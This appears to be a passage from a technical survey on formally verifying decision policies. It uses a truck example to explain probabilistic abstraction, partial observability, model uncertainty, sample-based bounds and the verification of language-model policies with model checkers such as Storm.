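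### Predicate abstraction with probabilities

The same paper extends policy predicate abstraction, which groups states by the truth values of chosen predicates, to these models. A transition from one group to another becomes a set of transitions with probabilities. For each operator, the algorithm looks in the group for a real state where the policy selects that operator, then records which group each outcome leads to and how likely it is. States in one group can give different results, and the algorithm assumes the worst combination, so the failure probability it calculates is an upper bound on the real one.

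For the hill policy with a 0.1 chance of a slide, the upper bound depends on the groups as follows.

| Groups | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| ditch, everything else | 1 |
| ditch, slide, everything else | 1 |
| ditch, slide, town, everything else | 0.05 |

In the first row, the large group contains the slide, so in the worst case the truck steers repeatedly until it hits the ditch. In the second row, the town and the junction are in the same group, so a truck that has crossed the hill can cross it again, and eventually it slides and crashes. Separating the town removes these repetitions.

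The lower bound comes from real unsafe runs. The run "drive, hill, steer" into the ditch has probability 0.05, so the policy fails with at least that probability, which is also the upper bound here. For the version that brakes, the shortest unsafe run also contributes 0.05. The run that returns to the hill once adds 0.0025, and longer runs add progressively less, bringing the total to about 0.053.

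If the upper bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm has to check whether the actual probability does too. It collects abstract paths to unsafe groups, most likely first, until their total probability exceeds the limit. As in the version without probabilities, a path may be impossible in the model, or the policy may choose different actions along it. Each path may also be possible on its own, but not all of them from the same starting state.

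For example, suppose a truck on an icy road slides left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.05. Sliding left puts it in the ditch only if it is empty, and sliding right only if it carries ten packages. If no predicate depends on the load, the abstract failure probability is 0.1. But the truck can't be empty and carry ten packages at the same time, so the real failure probability is at most 0.05. The algorithm takes one starting state for each path and adds a predicate that separates the two states, here "the load is at most 0".

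To estimate the failure probability itself, the algorithm lowers the limit whenever it proves the policy safe and raises it whenever it finds a real violation. It stops once the upper and lower bounds on the probability are close enough. Like the version without probabilities, it always finishes if it has enough time and memory.

Vinzent and colleagues changed their earlier benchmarks so that chance events can cause failures. In block-stacking, for example, a block may drop onto the table, and having too many blocks on the table is unsafe. They asked for bounds at most 0.05 apart and allowed 12 hours and four gigabytes per policy. The table shows seven of the 32 cases.

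| Problem | Neurons per layer | Applicability filter | Failure probability | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | yes | 0.41 to 0.65 | limit reached |
| Four blocks, cost-ignoring | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| Six blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| Eight blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 454 |
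| Sliding tiles, cost-ignoring | 64 | yes | 0.95 to 1 | 9,630 |
| Package transport | 16 | no | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |

The method finished on 16 of the 32 cases. Adding probabilities made building the abstract graph only slightly slower. Checking whether violations were real was often the slow part, and in eight cases the algorithm collected more than 10,000 paths.

No policy in the experiments has an upper bound below 0.19, so the experiments don't show whether the method can confirm a failure rate as low as one in 10,000 runs, which is closer to what a safety engineer would want to know.

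Vinzent and colleagues also tried five standard probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. These ran out of time or memory in every case but one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new method in less than 80. None of the five accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers had to translate each network into the checker's language, and for three of the checkers they also had to round its values. The results therefore reflect this translation more than model checking in general. COOL-MC avoids the translation, as Gross explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). It runs the policy in each state the policy reaches and passes only the resulting Markov chain to Storm. This works for any policy that reaches few enough states to list.

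*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles the opposite case, in which the environment is deterministic and the policy chooses at random. Its method also groups states. If a policy selects an action with probability 0.2 in one state of a group and 0.3 in another, the method stores the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 and calculates with the worst value in it. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, whereas the 2026 method covers runs of any length.

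### When the agent cannot see the state

So far, the driver has known the exact state. Now suppose that either the hill or the valley is icy, but not both, and that an icy road can put the truck in the ditch. The truck starts at the junction, where the driver can't wait and can't see which road is icy.

| True state | Take the hill | Take the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Ice on the hill | town or ditch | town |
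| Ice in the valley | town | town or ditch |

Both states are in the safe region, because each has an action that is certain to reach the town. But the two states look the same, so an observation-based policy, even one with memory, has to start with the same action in both. Each action is unsafe in one of the states, so no observation-based policy is safe here.

An agent's belief is the set of states it considers possible. Here the belief contains both states, and an action is safe only if it is safe in both. In probabilistic models, a belief also gives each state a probability, and *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) calls the set of states with positive probability its support. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.) The support is enough to decide whether a crash is possible.

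Hidden information can also make a goal harder to reach. In an example from *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020), a policy with access to the state always reaches the goal, but the best policy that uses only the current observation does so with probability 37/64, or about 0.58.

In conformant planning, where the agent observes nothing while it acts, a fixed list of actions can still be safe if the actions remove the danger. If the driver could spread grit on the hill, the plan "grit, hill" would work in both states without the driver knowing where the ice was.

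In planning with sensing, the agent's actions can depend on what it observes. Suppose the truck starts further back, at a road sign that shows which road is icy. Reading the sign reduces the belief to one state. At the junction the two states look the same, so the driver has to remember what the sign showed. A finite-state controller is a policy with this kind of memory. It chooses an action based on its current memory value and observation, then updates the memory. Here, the two memory values "take the hill" and "take the valley" are enough after the sign.

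To check a fixed controller, the verifier tracks pairs of a true state and a memory value. In probabilistic models, these pairs form an ordinary Markov chain, as *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) sets out. In the example, the search finds only two pairs at the junction:

- ice on the hill, with "take the valley" in memory, and
- ice in the valley, with "take the hill" in memory.

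Both lead to the town, so the controller is safe.

A crash could occur if there were ice on the hill and "take the hill" in memory, but no run produces this pair. A verifier that allowed every memory value in every state would raise a false alarm. Marzari and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty with recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a list of numbers. Existing methods usually include memory contents that real histories cannot produce, and they have no way to identify which ones to exclude.

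Finding a policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, but *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that finding a deterministic controller with a fixed amount of memory is NP-complete. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) constructs safe controllers and a certificate. The certificate gives the true states compatible with each memory value, and the memory values from which the controller can stay safe forever. It serves the same purpose as an inductive invariant under full observation.

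If the policy's observations are camera images, the verifier also needs a model of what the camera would show. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses an image-generating neural network for this. Its guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps and assumes that the generator is good enough for the verified system's reachable states to include every state the real system can reach.

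### When the model leaves something out

Suppose the truck model mistakenly omits the slide, so that T(junction, hill) = {town}. The depot, the junction and the town then form an inductive invariant for the hill policy. A verifier will report that the policy is safe, and the proof will be correct for this model, but the real truck can still end up in the ditch.

Adding an outcome that can't happen is a less dangerous mistake, because it can only cause a false alarm or make a planner too cautious. A wrong probability can make a calculated failure rate wrong, but it doesn't affect worst-case verification unless the model assigns probability 0 to an outcome that can occur.

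One way to allow for uncertainty is to verify a whole set of models. An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each probability, and the verifier assumes the worst values. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that it matters greatly whether a range includes 0. If every possible outcome has a lower limit above 0, verification reduces to analyzing an ordinary Markov decision process. For example, if the valley traffic moves with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 at each attempt, the truck eventually arrives with probability 1. If the range is from 0 to 0.5, the road may be blocked for good, because the probability may be 0.

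Giving each probability its own range can be too pessimistic when one cause affects several of them. If a route crosses two hills with the same ice, the worst case shouldn't combine different amounts of ice. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) expresses the probabilities as formulas with shared parameters and estimates those parameters from data. This gives substantially tighter results, but it relies on the formulas being right.

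### Learning the outcomes from samples

The ranges can come from observed transitions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical interval for each probability. If 1,000 trucks cross the hill without a slide, the 95 percent interval for the probability of a slide runs from 0 to about 0.0037. With that interval, the hill policy would meet a limit of 0.01 even if every slide ended in the ditch. But as with testing in a simulator, samples alone can't prove that slides are impossible.

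The usual solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some known probability *p*<sub>min</sub>. After 1,000 successful crossings, the interval for reaching the town starts at about 0.996, which leaves at most about 0.004 for any other outcome. If *p*<sub>min</sub> is 0.01, that is enough to rule out other outcomes. If it is 0.001, the tester needs about 3,700 successful crossings to rule them out. If slides occur once in 10,000 crossings, both assumed values are too high, and the tester may wrongly conclude that slides are impossible.

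Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used such intervals to build shields that keep the failure probability below a limit. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. The shields that could be built stayed within the limit in tests, while shields based on single estimated probabilities often exceeded it at small and moderate sample sizes. Each test had only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so small violations could have gone unnoticed. Their proof that the shields keep to the limit is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

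*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies the same difficulty for a fixed policy that should reach its goal with probability 1. Its certificate assigns each state a number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step. The expected number of steps to the goal is a natural choice. If the valley traffic moves with probability 0.5, this number is 4 at the depot, 3 at the junction, 2 on the valley road and 0 in the town. An attempt on the valley road either reaches the town or stays on the road, with equal probability, so the number falls from 2 to an average of 1.

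Akshay and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn or check such a certificate from a number of samples that depends only on the model's size and the required confidence. If the traffic never moves in the samples, the road may be slow or permanently blocked, and a slower road takes more samples to distinguish from a blocked one. Knowing *p*<sub>min</sub> makes learning possible, although the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal.

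They also show that a certificate from an estimated model holds for the real one if the total error in the probabilities, times the certificate's largest value, is below 1. For the truck, this allows a total error of 0.25, so the condition holds only if the true probability that the traffic moves is between 0.375 and 0.625. In fact the certificate is valid for any positive probability *q*, because the number on the valley road falls by 2*q* on average. The condition was also stricter than necessary in the experiments, where it failed on three of the seven test models although the certificate was valid on all of them.

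In continuous control problems, a set of permitted disturbances can replace the list of outcomes. Curcio and colleagues include modelling errors, sensor noise and actuator faults in theirs. Their sampling certificate depends on real disturbances resembling the simulated ones, so it does not cover a gust of wind stronger than any in the simulation.

### Checking one decision or the whole run

Some verification methods check only single decisions, as in the earlier query about the icy hill, so they don't need a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. In their example, an obstacle is directly in front of a robot, and the verifier checks that no sensor reading within a given error makes the robot drive forward. Policy verification is multi-step because it covers whole runs.

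A single-decision check doesn't use outcomes, so it can't miss one, but someone must already know which decisions are dangerous. For the truck, a useful rule would be "never take the hill when it is icy", but a person who doesn't know about the slide has no reason to write it. "Never steer in a slide" would be a poor rule. The valley policy may break it by prescribing steering in a slide, even though the truck never slides under that policy, and a truck that follows the rule by braking can still end up in the ditch.

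Small errors can also add up over a run even if each decision passes its own check. Yet only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover several steps, and no standard benchmarks exist for comparing them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot policies, describes a similar trade-off. Methods that check a discrete model of the environment are the most formal but scale worst, while searching for failures needs fewer assumptions and scales better but can't prove safety.

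### Language models as policies

A verifier can check a whole run without analysing the policy's internal structure. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used COOL-MC to verify language models that choose actions. For each state, the tool writes a prompt describing it, extracts an action from the model's answer and adds the possible next states. Storm then calculates the failure probability. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gives the same answer.

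They tested five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In one task, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. Four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it visited only four cells and the shortest route to the goal has seven, so it never reached the goal and was safe in the same way as the waiting policy.

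The largest Markov chain had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. One model that reasons before answering took more than four hours for 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on a share-trading task. The failure rates are out of date because much stronger models now exist. However, the method still needs an answer for every reachable state, so at one second per answer, a million states would take over 11 days. A result applies only to the exact prompt, seed and answer-reading program used in the test.

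Gross avoids these calls during verification by having a language model write the weights of a small neural network, which serves as the policy. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, did this for three environments. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the best possible probability of meeting the requirement. A harder task required the agent to keep a reserve of fuel. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely, which raised agreement to 98.4 percent but violated the fuel requirement. Given Storm's result, it corrected the weights in one round.

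Many language-model agents base their actions on a long history of messages and tool calls, so a complete state would have to include that whole history. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that keep only selected facts, such as whether a user has logged in or private data has been exposed. One system, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to warn of danger, with statistical bounds on the error.
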